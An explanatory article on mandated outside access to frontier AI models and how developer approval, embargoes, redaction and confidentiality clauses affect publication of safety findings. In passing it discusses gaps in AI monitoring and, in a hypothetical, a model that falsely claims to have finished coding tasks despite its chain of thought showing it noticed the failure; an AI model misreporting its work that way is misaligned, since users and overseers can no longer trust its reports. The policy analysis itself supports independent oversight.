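# Publication rights and developer review in mandated access to frontier AI models

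## Mandated model access and the conditions attached to publishing

Mandated access to frontier AI models is access that a law or regulator requires a developer to give qualified outsiders, such as academic researchers, auditors or specialist testing organisations. Voluntary access is access that a developer can refuse, narrow or end. Both usually come with an access agreement, a contract or official decision that sets what the outsiders may see, do and publish. Some agreements let the developer keep information secret, read findings before publication, delay them or remove parts of them. Supporters of mandated access want findings that do not depend on the developer's goodwill, and they worry that these terms return much of the control that the mandate took from developers. But developers have trade secrets to protect, and a few findings could help someone cause serious harm if published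 in full.

### Models, weights and levels of access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, typically a large language model like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Lawmakers have tended to define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

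A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards or pass it on, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, while developers of closed models keep them and give customers access through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Rights of access matter mostly for closed models, and most of all for non-public ones, meaning models or versions that the developer has not released to the general public.

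*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels of increasing depth. With black-box access, an outsider sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of the intermediate values it computes (activations). White-box access provides all of the activations and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if the weights changed, and lets the outsider fine-tune the model (train it further).

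Definitions of white-box access vary, but it need not involve holding the weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the think tank RUSI with support from Google, count the weights, the architecture and the training data as part of it. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements where an outsider runs some grey-box and white-box analyses through an API while the developer keeps the parameters. A law could therefore grant deep inspection without giving anyone else a copy of the model.

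The public version of a model is poorly suited to safety research because its guardrails hide what the underlying model can do, and its request limits can leave testers with too few results for sound statistics. If a model doesn't explain how to make a pathogen, testers cannot easily tell whether it was unable to or was trained to refuse. Access to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, largely resolves this, and seeing the chain of thought also helps. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous capability. They expect fewer false positives too, because testers with more time and context can recheck an odd result before reporting it. They also want testers to keep access to a fixed version of the model after the developer replaces it, because otherwise nobody can repeat the work.

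Information and time matter as well as depth of access. A tester who knows what was in the training data, or what the developer's own tests found, can look for the gaps. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the testing organisation Apollo Research each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model.

Deeper access to a model creates more risks, and much of the text of an access agreement deals with them. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from its word probabilities alone. Someone who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters learns how to get past them, and a tester who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

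### What laws and proposals provide

As of 5 December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States gives independent researchers a right to a frontier model's weights. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Its *Article 92* lets the European Commission demand access to a model for itself and for experts it appoints, and the draft implementing rules included weights among the things it could request, according to the law firm CMS. But those experts carry out the Commission's evaluation, not their own research. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to non-public data, as *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes, but only to data belonging to very large online platforms and search engines.

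The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a companion document to the AI Act, contains something closer to a researcher's right. Its safety provisions appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional and that developers can show they comply with the Act by other means. A developer that signs takes on two separate duties towards outside evaluators.

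Under the Code, a developer must bring in qualified independent evaluators before putting a model on the market, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. Evaluators get access suited to the task, which may include activations and gradients, and the Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. If they need commercially confidential information, they must first agree to protect it. The appendix that requires independent evaluation contains no term on whether evaluators may publish.

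After releasing a model, the developer must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety measures, which is usually not public. The developer chooses the evaluators using criteria it must publish. The Code bars the developer from retaliating, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or publishing if they meet certain conditions. One condition is that they follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. The clause does not specify who decides whether a case is exceptional.

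American law instead gives access to auditors. The Illinois act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the act as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit. The audit checks only whether the developer has complied with the act and followed its own safety framework. Auditors may see everything reasonably necessary for that, including unredacted versions of documents published with redactions. The developer may forbid them to take notes or make copies, require them to read on its premises, and bind them to confidentiality.

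The auditor writes the report, and the developer must publish a summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. State officials also receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, which is a little odd, because the drafters exempted any unredacted report that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests.

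Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California does require large developers to disclose whether outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk, and it allows redactions on much the same grounds as Illinois, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

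A federal bill would go further than any of these states. Representative Jay Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, and in September it was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. For large developers it would create an annual audit that closely follows the Illinois model, except that a developer who redacts a published document must send the full text to the responsible Under Secretary of Commerce. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organisation", which would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate as well as whether the developer had kept its own promises.

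The bill's terms for these verifiers are the most detailed in any of the American texts:

- The developer must give them unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems on request. The clause does not name weights, though "systems" could arguably reach them.
- Confidentiality requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to trade secrets and confidential business information.
- The verifier must describe in its report any material limit on scope, access or information.
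- The report goes to the Under Secretary and to the developer at the same moment, so the developer has no chance to edit what the official reads.
- The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days. The permitted grounds form a closed list, and each redaction may go only as far as is reasonably necessary.
- If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full report to do so.

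All of this concerns auditors and verifiers whom the developer hires. The bill gives academics no right of access and the verifier no separate right to publish.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) comes closest to proposing mandated access for researchers. The paper describes software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets outsiders compute results from data or models they cannot copy. It reports that in deployments so far, model owners have remained free to approve or deny every research question, and it suggests legislation as a backstop for important projects that an owner would rather decline. Its example is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The suggestion addresses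 the refusal of projects more than the editing of findings.

### The conditions

Prepublication review is the developer's reading of a draft before publication. The term leaves open what the developer may do after reading, and agreements differ a good deal on that point. The conditions that come up most often are these:

- A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids sharing information defined in it as confidential. A tester learns how much data went into training and may use the figure to plan experiments, but may not print it.
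- A comment right allows the developer to read a draft and object, with the final decision left to the authors. The developer writes back that the team set the model up wrongly, and the team reruns the test, answers the objection in print or ignores it.
- Under an approval right the developer can stop publication, wholly or in part, by withholding consent. A team finds that a safeguard fails on one prompt in five, the developer says no, and the result stays in a drawer.
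- An embargo is a period during which the authors may not publish finished findings. The work is complete in March and the agreement holds it until the model's release in May.
- Redaction is the removal or masking of particular passages, figures or data. An audit report appears on the developer's website with the paragraph on who can reach the weights blacked out.
- Limits on scope fix which questions, model versions, tools or periods of time the agreement covers. A developer admits a team to test for help with cyberattacks and rules out tests on biological weapons.

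In practice these conditions overlap. An embargo with no end date works as an approval right. So can an NDA, if it defines confidential information so broadly that authors cannot know what is safe to publish without asking. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded that OpenAI's pre-release testers needed prior approval to publish because an NDA covered their work. With redaction, much depends on who decides what to remove. In Illinois the developer decides, and under the federal bill the developer decides but an official can check.

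### Five parts of independence

An outsider's independence from a developer can be divided into five parts: choosing the question, choosing the method, reaching the conclusion, publishing it, and keeping access afterwards. An outsider can be independent in some of these and not in others.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison, based partly on information from the companies, shows that evaluators who choose their own testing methods do not always control how the results are reported. Google DeepMind's outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, but the company's staff then rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. Anthropic and xAI let evaluators publish under their own names after company review and possible redaction. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that its evaluators could publish without approval after the model's release.

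The table compares each condition with the five parts. Its entries follow from the definitions above, but a particular contract may do more or less than they indicate.

| Condition | Question | Method | Conclusion | Publishing | Later access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | – | Limits whom the team can consult | – | Keeps confidential facts out | A breach can end it |
| Comment right | – | – | Developer can argue for changes | Adds the time needed to read | – |
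| Approval right | Team may avoid topics likely to meet refusal | – | Team may soften findings to win consent | Developer can stop it | – |
| Embargo | – | – | – | Delays it | – |
| Redaction | – | – | Can remove the evidence readers need to check it | Removes parts | – |
| Limits on scope | Rule some questions out | Rule out tools, versions or time | Narrow what the results can support | – | Can tighten at renewal |

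The last column is nearly empty because agreements seldom need a clause for it. Under voluntary access, a developer that dislikes a paper can decline to invite its authors back. Researchers who work without any agreement face a similar risk. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers, found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research, and reported that companies often suspend researchers who report flaws. The EU Code's ban on retaliation partly addresses this risk, but it does not oblige a developer to select the same evaluators for its next model. The Illinois act forbids a developer to make an auditor's pay depend on the results, but the developer still chooses its auditor each year.

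## The case against letting developers approve findings

One argument against approval rights is that they undermine the purpose of mandating access. A legislature that requires a developer to open its model has decided that accounts from the developer and from people the developer chose to let in aren't enough. If the access agreement then lets the developer withhold consent to publication, the public still learns only what the developer is willing to disclose.

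Most arguments against developer approval concern evaluators whom a developer hires or invites, but the reasoning also applies to mandated access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines arrangements in which outsiders work inside a company with access much like an employee's. After reviewing the first reports from such arrangements, the paper calls for "guarantees that developers cannot block publication of evaluators' findings". The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive details. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether anything removed mattered to their conclusions.

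Auditors have reached a similar position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lets a company respond to an audit but doesn't give it the final say. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it is the founding framework of AVERI, an organisation launched under Miles Brundage, who earlier led policy research at OpenAI. Under the framework, a company may correct factual errors, supply evidence the auditors missed and answer their preliminary conclusions, all at fixed points in the process. Its objections go on record, and where appropriate into the final report, so that readers can see how the auditors dealt with them. If the two sides cannot agree on a redaction, an arbitrator or a standard-setting body decides.

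Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the civil society group Humane Intelligence, has criticized the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports. Giving outsiders access but letting developers approve their findings fixes only part of this problem, because outsiders write the tests but the company still decides whether anyone sees the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a growing literature holding that evaluations are credible only if outsiders can examine models independently of developers.

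Some developers accept part of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material, but not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. So the dispute is more about who decides whether a particular cut protects a secret than about whether suppression is acceptable. An adverse finding about an internal system will usually contain something confidential. If the developer has the final say on what counts as confidential, a rule against cutting unfavourable findings may not restrain it much.

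### How a veto can distort the record

Most simply, a developer can block publication by refusing consent. Charnock and colleagues discuss a milder version called an exit clause, which lets the developer stop the findings from appearing but still requires public disclosure of the engagement's purpose and dates. They warn that disclosing only that a review took place can mislead readers, who may take the developer's participation as evidence that its practices were adequate. Blocking also biases the published evidence as a whole. If five teams test a safeguard, two find that it fails and the developer blocks both, then anyone who later surveys the published work will find that the safeguard succeeded in all three published tests.

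Editing is harder to notice because a report does appear. A developer with an approval right can demand changes in return for its consent, and those changes can mislead readers without adding anything false. A draft might say that a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 planted attacks, while the published version says that it caught most of them. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators may feel pressure to leave a near-miss out of a summary because it caused no harm, even though it exposed an important weakness. Cuts to the passage on limitations can be just as misleading. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "portfolio blindness", where an audit correctly finds that a company's flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal model. A reader who never learns which models the audit left out will probably assume that the finding applies to the whole company.

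A developer that doesn't want to refuse approval can delay it instead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A few weeks to close a security hole is easy to justify. But if an approval right has no deadline, the developer can keep asking for comments until it has replaced the model and nobody uses the old one, and only then approve the paper. Findings about frontier models go out of date quickly, so a six-month delay can remove most of a paper's value to readers. The EU Code's cap of 30 business days limits this, with an exception for cases of necessity.

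Evaluators may also soften their findings without being asked, if they depend on the developer for future work or have grown close to its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that forbidding payment by results does not solve this, because an auditor may still believe that "future work, or continued access, depends on favorable findings". SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the same complaint more harshly about METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and writes that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges is asking whether METR can act as a check like a bank regulator, which is a higher bar than publishing freely, but in either case evaluators have a reason for caution if the developer can revoke their access.

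An approval right adds a legal risk to the commercial one, since publishing without consent would breach the contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that auditors typically have far less capital than developers and may fear a lawsuit even over results they reported in good faith. Researchers without any agreement show some of the same caution. Stanford HAI reported, based on its authors' experience of testing models, that the threat of account restrictions can make researchers reluctant to look into certain risks. It is hard to say how common self-censorship is under access agreements, because even a full archive of the developer's edits would not show the questions a team decided not to ask.

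The last route is through the selection of researchers. Stanford HAI found that companies generally pick the members of their own researcher access programmes, which makes favouritism more likely. A veto narrows the pool further, because a university that won't sign away control of publication drops out, and so might a researcher who expects to find something serious and wants to be free to report it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer free to decide when reviews take place may also commission them when it expects good results. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. A mandate under which a regulator picks the researchers would prevent much of this, but some of the selection would return if researchers had to accept a veto before starting.

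### What a clean report is worth

An invented example illustrates how much these distortions can mislead a reader. Suppose researchers study 1,000 models once each, and 200 of the models (20%) have a serious flaw. A study finds an existing flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The studies then produce 160 adverse reports and 840 clean ones, and 40 of the clean reports are on flawed models.

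- Without any interference, 40 of the 840 clean reports are about flawed models. A reader of a clean report should therefore put the chance of a flaw at 40/840, or 4.8%, down from 20% before the study.
- Suppose that review turns half of the adverse reports into clean ones. This adds 80 reports to the clean pile, all of them about flawed models. The chance becomes (40 + 80)/(840 + 80) = 120/920, or 13%.
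- Suppose instead that review blocks half of the adverse reports, and that 30% of the clean studies go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a team running out of money or losing interest. The other adverse reports all appear. The unpublished studies are then the 80 blocked ones and 252 clean ones (30% of 840). All 80 of the blocked studies concern flawed models, and so do 12 of the clean ones (30% of the 40 missed flaws). If a reader knows that a study took place and no report has appeared, the chance of a flaw is (80 + 12)/(80 + 252) = 92/332, or 27.7%.

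Developers' edits make published reports less reliable. A clean report is still evidence that a model has no flaw, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Choosing less thorough testers has a similar effect, even without edits. If 200 of 1,000 models are flawed and the testers catch only half of them, 100 of the 900 clean reports, or 11%, will be for flawed models.

Blocking, by contrast, leaves the published clean reports as reliable as before (28 of 588 concern flawed models, which is again 4.8%) but hides bad findings among the studies that never appear. A reader who knows that a model was studied but that the study never appeared should put the chance that the model is flawed at 27.7%, up from the 20% they would assume if nobody had studied it. If the developer had blocked nothing, that chance would be only 4.8% (12 of 252).

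But readers can learn from the absence of a report only if they know that a study began. Suppose researchers have studied half of all models and nobody outside knows which half. For every 1,000 studied models there are then 1,000 unstudied ones, of which 200 are flawed. Of these 2,000 models, 1,332 have no published report, and 292 of those are flawed, so a model without a report has a 21.9% chance of being flawed. If researchers have studied only one model in ten, the chance is 20.3%, barely above the 20% that a reader would assume knowing nothing about the model. The developer has blocked as many findings as before, but readers can no longer tell which models to suspect.

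Developers can also hide blocked reports among studies that go unpublished for ordinary reasons. If only 10% of studies that found no flaw went unpublished, there would be a 51% chance that a known but unpublished study had found one. If all of them were published, any known but unpublished study would certainly have found a flaw, so blocking a report would reveal roughly what the developer wanted to hide. This is part of the appeal of public registers of studies.

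Some evaluators already announce their work in advance. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, described what the organisation planned to assess over six weeks, what it expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) said that an essential part of the arrangement was OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo has also said it will publish two reports, so people will know to ask why if one doesn't appear. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies the same logic to access and recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company withholds it without adequate justification, as established auditing standards provide.

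The figures in the example are made up, and real readers don't know how often review changes a report. The size of the effect depends heavily on that rate. If review never altered or blocked anything, the figure for a clean report would be 4.8%, and the veto would have done no harm in these ways.

### A veto that nobody uses

A developer's record of never refusing consent is weak evidence that its veto has no influence, because authors can censor themselves before the developer sees a draft. If the authors in the example expect objections and soften half of their adverse reports, a clean report carries the same 13% chance of a flaw, even though the developer has refused nothing.

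The veto also changes the negotiation over a draft. Authors may give up several smaller points to keep the main finding, even when the developer's objection is weak and they would have published despite it if the developer could only comment. The developer can then truthfully report that it approved the paper.

Readers also usually can't check whether the developer used its power. A reader might think it equally likely that the developer leaves reports alone and that it turns half of the adverse ones into clean ones. Averaging the two cases gives 80 flawed models among 880 clean reports, or 9.1%. If the developer in fact left every report alone, this estimate is nearly twice as high as it should be, even though it is reasonable given what the reader knows. An honest developer's good results therefore persuade people less than they should, which gives a developer that expects to do well in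 independent studies some reason to give up the veto voluntarily.

### Whether some access beats none

The most common objection is that developers control the models, so some researchers who refuse every agreement with a veto will get no more access than ordinary customers. Charnock and colleagues, who oppose letting developers block findings, concede that an exit clause could make developers more willing to take part.

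Access can also do good without publication. When METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found a bug that left some calls to subagents (helper agents that another AI agent starts) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours, and the fix would have been just as useful if the finding had never been published.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) combines this view with criticism. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, announced in November 2026, to admit staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but argued that it did not meet chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers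 worry it won't be enough* (2026) also thought it fell far short. Their complaints were largely about restricted access, but the choice is similar, since an outsider can accept a limited offer while saying publicly that it is limited.

The invented example supports the objection up to a point. With no studies, the public learns of none of the 200 flaws. If studies go ahead and review turns half of the adverse reports into clean ones, the public learns of 80, and a clean report still lowers the estimated chance of a flaw from 20% to 13%. A reader who knows about the editing and allows for it is better off than with no studies.

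Readers who don't account for a developer's veto over findings can make worse decisions than they would have made with no study. Suppose a hospital will adopt a model only if the chance of a serious flaw is below 10%. With no study, it faces a 20% chance and declines. If it reads a clean report and assumes it is independent, it estimates 4.8% and adopts the model. Once the veto is taken into account, the chance is actually 13%, so the hospital should still have declined. The developer could also advertise that outsiders had examined its model.

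The objection is strongest when the developer can refuse access, the main purpose is to find and fix problems, and readers know about the veto. Even when access is voluntary, developers may not require a veto. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* in 2026 and let it publish without their approval, although some supporting context was removed from the text. A researcher who assumes that access always requires a veto may concede more than the developer would have insisted on.

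The objection that refusing a developer veto means losing access mostly fails when access is mandated. If the law requires the developer to open the model and a regulator enforces the requirement, researchers can refuse the veto and still get access.

However, legislators may still face a choice between some access and none while writing the law, because a mandate might pass only if it lets developers approve findings. Supporters could reasonably accept that bargain if researchers may announce each study and its terms, and if an official with the power to act receives the full findings, as the federal bill would require for its verifiers. The developer could then keep findings from the public but not from the government. The bargain looks much worse if only the developer sees the unedited report and regulators or customers treat a clean report as clearance to use the model.

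## The case for developer review before publication

Developers' first argument for reviewing findings before publication is that deep access reveals a lot of sensitive information. METR (2026) sorts the data it works with into four classes, and the most sensitive includes model architectures, training processes, release dates and incidents inside AI companies. Competitors would like to have most of this. A developer that shares it relies on the evaluator to keep it secure and to judge which details are harmless to publish, and reviewing the draft is the developer's last chance to catch a misjudgement.

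OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as the two reasons for approving outside assessors' publications before they appear. A further argument is that a developer that cannot see what outsiders are about to publish may show them less, so evaluators who are free to publish without review could have much less worth publishing.

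### What a draft can give away

Many leaks would be accidental. In the parts of its confidentiality rules that it has published, METR warns staff against naming a developer in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or betting on prediction markets about matters they have inside knowledge of. Even confirming that METR has no access to a certain model can let a listener work out by elimination which model it does have. METR also discourages staff from remarking, outside official communications, that no lab has a model close to managing some task.

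A paper can unintentionally reveal information about an unreleased model without naming it. Suppose rivals know that a team is testing one developer's unreleased model, and the team writes that no model it has seen can carry out a certain cyberattack. The rivals can infer that the unreleased model can't carry out that attack, even though the team thought the sentence was harmless.

METR refers to non-public models by animal codenames, rehearses awkward questions with new staff and keeps a log of slips and near misses. If an organisation that careful needs such a log, a university group working under its first access agreement would probably benefit from having the developer check its draft. Outside researchers also can't recognise some secrets. For example, a prompt-length limit in a test log might match that of a product due out next month, and only the developer's staff would notice.

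Test results can be sensitive too, because they can show an attacker where a model's known weaknesses and defences are. Hurel and colleagues assessed the security risks of different kinds of evaluator access and rated the risk of accidental exposure from evaluation data and results as high. They based their ratings largely on expert judgement and call them indicative.

Sometimes the confidential information belongs to someone other than the developer. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview under confidentiality terms, which Anthropic loosened in May 2026 so that partners could share key information more widely. An unnamed company spokesperson says in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* that the partners had asked for the protections at the outset. This is plausible, although it also suits Anthropic to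 say so. A company that finds vulnerabilities in its own software has good reason to keep them secret until it has fixed them.

The accuracy argument is strongest when outsiders depend on a tool that only the developer understands well. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and an internal tool, Anthropic Insights, returned the grouped answers. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves. Some questions that had worked well on a public set of chats gave misleading categories when the tool applied them to real Claude traffic.

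Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that if a researcher asks Claude to criticise each conversation and gives it no way to answer that nothing was wrong, Claude will find a fault in every one, however small. An unwary researcher could then report that all 250,000 conversations contained a problem. Anthropic read the partners' first write-ups and asked for some corrections to how they had described the tool's methods. This review probably benefited readers of those studies.

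There is also some evidence for the incentive argument. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 UK government paper that lists worries about commercially sensitive information among the reasons evaluators struggle to get what they need. This shows that developers hold back when they fear for their secrets, but not that they need power over the conclusions before they will share.

### Which reasons support a veto

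The need for factual accuracy supports giving developers a right to comment before publication, but little more. Most authors want to fix a mistake once someone points it out. If they refuse, the developer can publish a reply, and it usually has the data to make the reply convincing. METR showed several AI companies its account of two attacks on METR's own systems before publishing it in August 2026, and made minor wording changes after their feedback. An approval right would also let the developer block a finding that is correct, or one that the two sides dispute in good faith.

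Developers make mistakes too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, observes that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle problems, such as errors in the original set-up or results that change with small differences in wording. It would be odd to give either developers or outside assessors the final word on accuracy, since both can be wrong.

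An evaluator could consider a developer's comments without giving the developer a veto. OpenAI handled outside comments this way before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. It asked outside assessors to review its tests of how dangerous someone could make the models by retraining them, recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

Trade secrets are a good reason to give the developer more than a comment right, because a secret cannot be taken back once it is published. Under a comment right, the evaluator decides whether a detail is harmless. If the evaluator is wrong, the developer can sue, but a court cannot undo what rivals have learned about how the model was trained, and an evaluator that is a small non-profit could not pay for the damage. This argument covers particular facts, such as the make-up of the training data, but not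 the evaluator's judgement of the model.

METR made roughly this distinction in its 2026 exercise with four developers, who could not block the report. According to METR's own summary, carried in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, they could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted it.

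Sometimes a confidential fact is also a finding. Suppose a team finds that a company monitors only 40% of its internal AI agents. The figure is confidential security information and also the main finding, so if the company can remove it, the company has some control over the conclusion. The team could still write that monitoring fell well short of complete coverage, which would warn readers while giving an attacker less information. But if the company had the right to approve the whole paper, it could remove that sentence too.

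If a paper would reveal an unreleased product, the concern is mostly timing, and the developer needs an embargo until launch, with a fixed end date in case the launch never comes. Developers also need time to fix security flaws before the details are published. Hazardous findings, whose details could help someone cause serious harm, are harder to handle because the danger may outlast any embargo and it isn't obvious that the developer should be the one to judge it.

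The reasons for review justify several limited powers. A general approval right would include all of these powers and is simpler to write into a contract, which may be part of its appeal to company lawyers. But it would also let the developer block publication of findings to which none of the reasons apply.

### OpenAI's published clauses

In November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts to illustrate its contracts with outside organisations that test models before release. The excerpts come from more than one contract, since two call the outsider a "Supplier" and the third uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party". The two supplier excerpts word their definitions of confidential information differently, so they may also come from different contracts. Each excerpt can only be read on its own, and another clause in the same contract might change its effect.

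A hypothetical finding helps show what the clauses do. OpenAI gives a team a pre-release model on 1 March and releases a slightly later version to the public on 1 May. In March the team finds that the model falsely claims to have finished a coding task in 30 of 200 runs. In 24 of those, the raw chain of thought shows that the model had noticed the failure. In June the team repeats the test on the public version as an ordinary customer and finds 18 false claims in 200 runs.

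#### The research publications clause

One excerpt gives the supplier a right to use its work for research and academic publication. The wording allows for contracts in which OpenAI owns the work and licenses this right back to the people who did it. The right comes with three conditions:

- The use may not be commercial.
- It may not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission.
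- The supplier must submit the work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing or disclosing anything.

Confidential information here includes the outputs of non-public models and any work the supplier created or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the supplier's proposed publication date. The definition also covers separate versions and snapshots of a model.

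In April, the team's results are confidential, and the team cannot publish them without OpenAI's written consent. If OpenAI had released the exact version the team tested on 1 May, the outputs would no longer be confidential on this ground. But it released a later version, and the March snapshot the team tested may never become public.

Even if the secrecy had lapsed, the team would still need approval, because the approval requirement has no exception for public models. The excerpt also doesn't list grounds for refusal or set a deadline for a reply. Confidentiality can't justify an approval power that continues after the information is no longer confidential. OpenAI's other stated reason is accuracy, which a right to comment would serve.

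The June result is harder to classify. The team got it from a public model as an ordinary customer, which suggests that the team needs no permission to publish it. But if the team designed the test as part of its work for OpenAI, the company could argue that a paper using the test still needs approval.

#### The supplier confidentiality clause

A second excerpt defines confidential information more broadly. It covers anything the supplier learns about OpenAI's business, products or technology while doing the work, the supplier's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. The definition excludes information that becomes public through no fault of the supplier, that the supplier can show it already rightfully held, or that it rightfully receives from someone else without restriction. The supplier may use everything else only to perform services for OpenAI.

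Under this clause, the March results remain the supplier's work product after the release on 1 May, since releasing a model doesn't make a test result public. If OpenAI published the figure of 30 failures in its own report on the model, the team could repeat it, but couldn't add that the model had noticed 24 of them unless OpenAI had published that too. The excerpt contains no end date and no right to publish, though either might appear elsewhere in the contract.

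Keeping the agreement's own terms secret is hard to defend on the grounds OpenAI gives. Although a company may reasonably want to hide what it pays, the clause as written would also stop the team from telling readers that OpenAI had to approve the paper, or that the contract had ruled out certain tests. Without that information, readers could not allow for the developer's influence. OpenAI partly fixed this by publishing the excerpts, which anyone can now discuss.

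#### The exceptions clause

The remaining excerpt lists exceptions to a duty of confidentiality. The duty lasts for two years after a piece of information is disclosed or, if the information is a trade secret, for as long as it remains one. Researchers may include information in a non-commercial or academic publication if OpenAI has approved it in writing beforehand, or if it results from a version of OpenAI's technology that is generally available to the public. The second exception expressly excludes results from versions that were not generally available. The clause also exempts information developed independently by people without access to OpenAI's secrets, and it permits disclosures required by a law or court if the researcher tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

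This is the most generous of the excerpts. Nothing in it requires the team to seek approval for the June result, so the team can report 18 false claims in 200 runs even if OpenAI objects. Without approval, the team can't publish the March results until two years after disclosure, or longer if OpenAI can show that they reveal a trade secret. An ordinary failure rate doesn't seem like a trade secret, but a small team might not want to argue that in court.

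Two years is a sensible limit for business information, but for a finding about a frontier model it is close to a ban. During those two years, the team could show that the public version makes false claims, but not that the earlier version made them more often. It therefore couldn't show how much OpenAI's changes before release had helped, even if the comparison favored OpenAI.

The team also can't reproduce the chain-of-thought result, because OpenAI doesn't show customers the raw text. The exception for public versions works well for behaviour that any customer could observe, but it does little for findings that need deeper access, which are the ones mandated access is supposed to produce.

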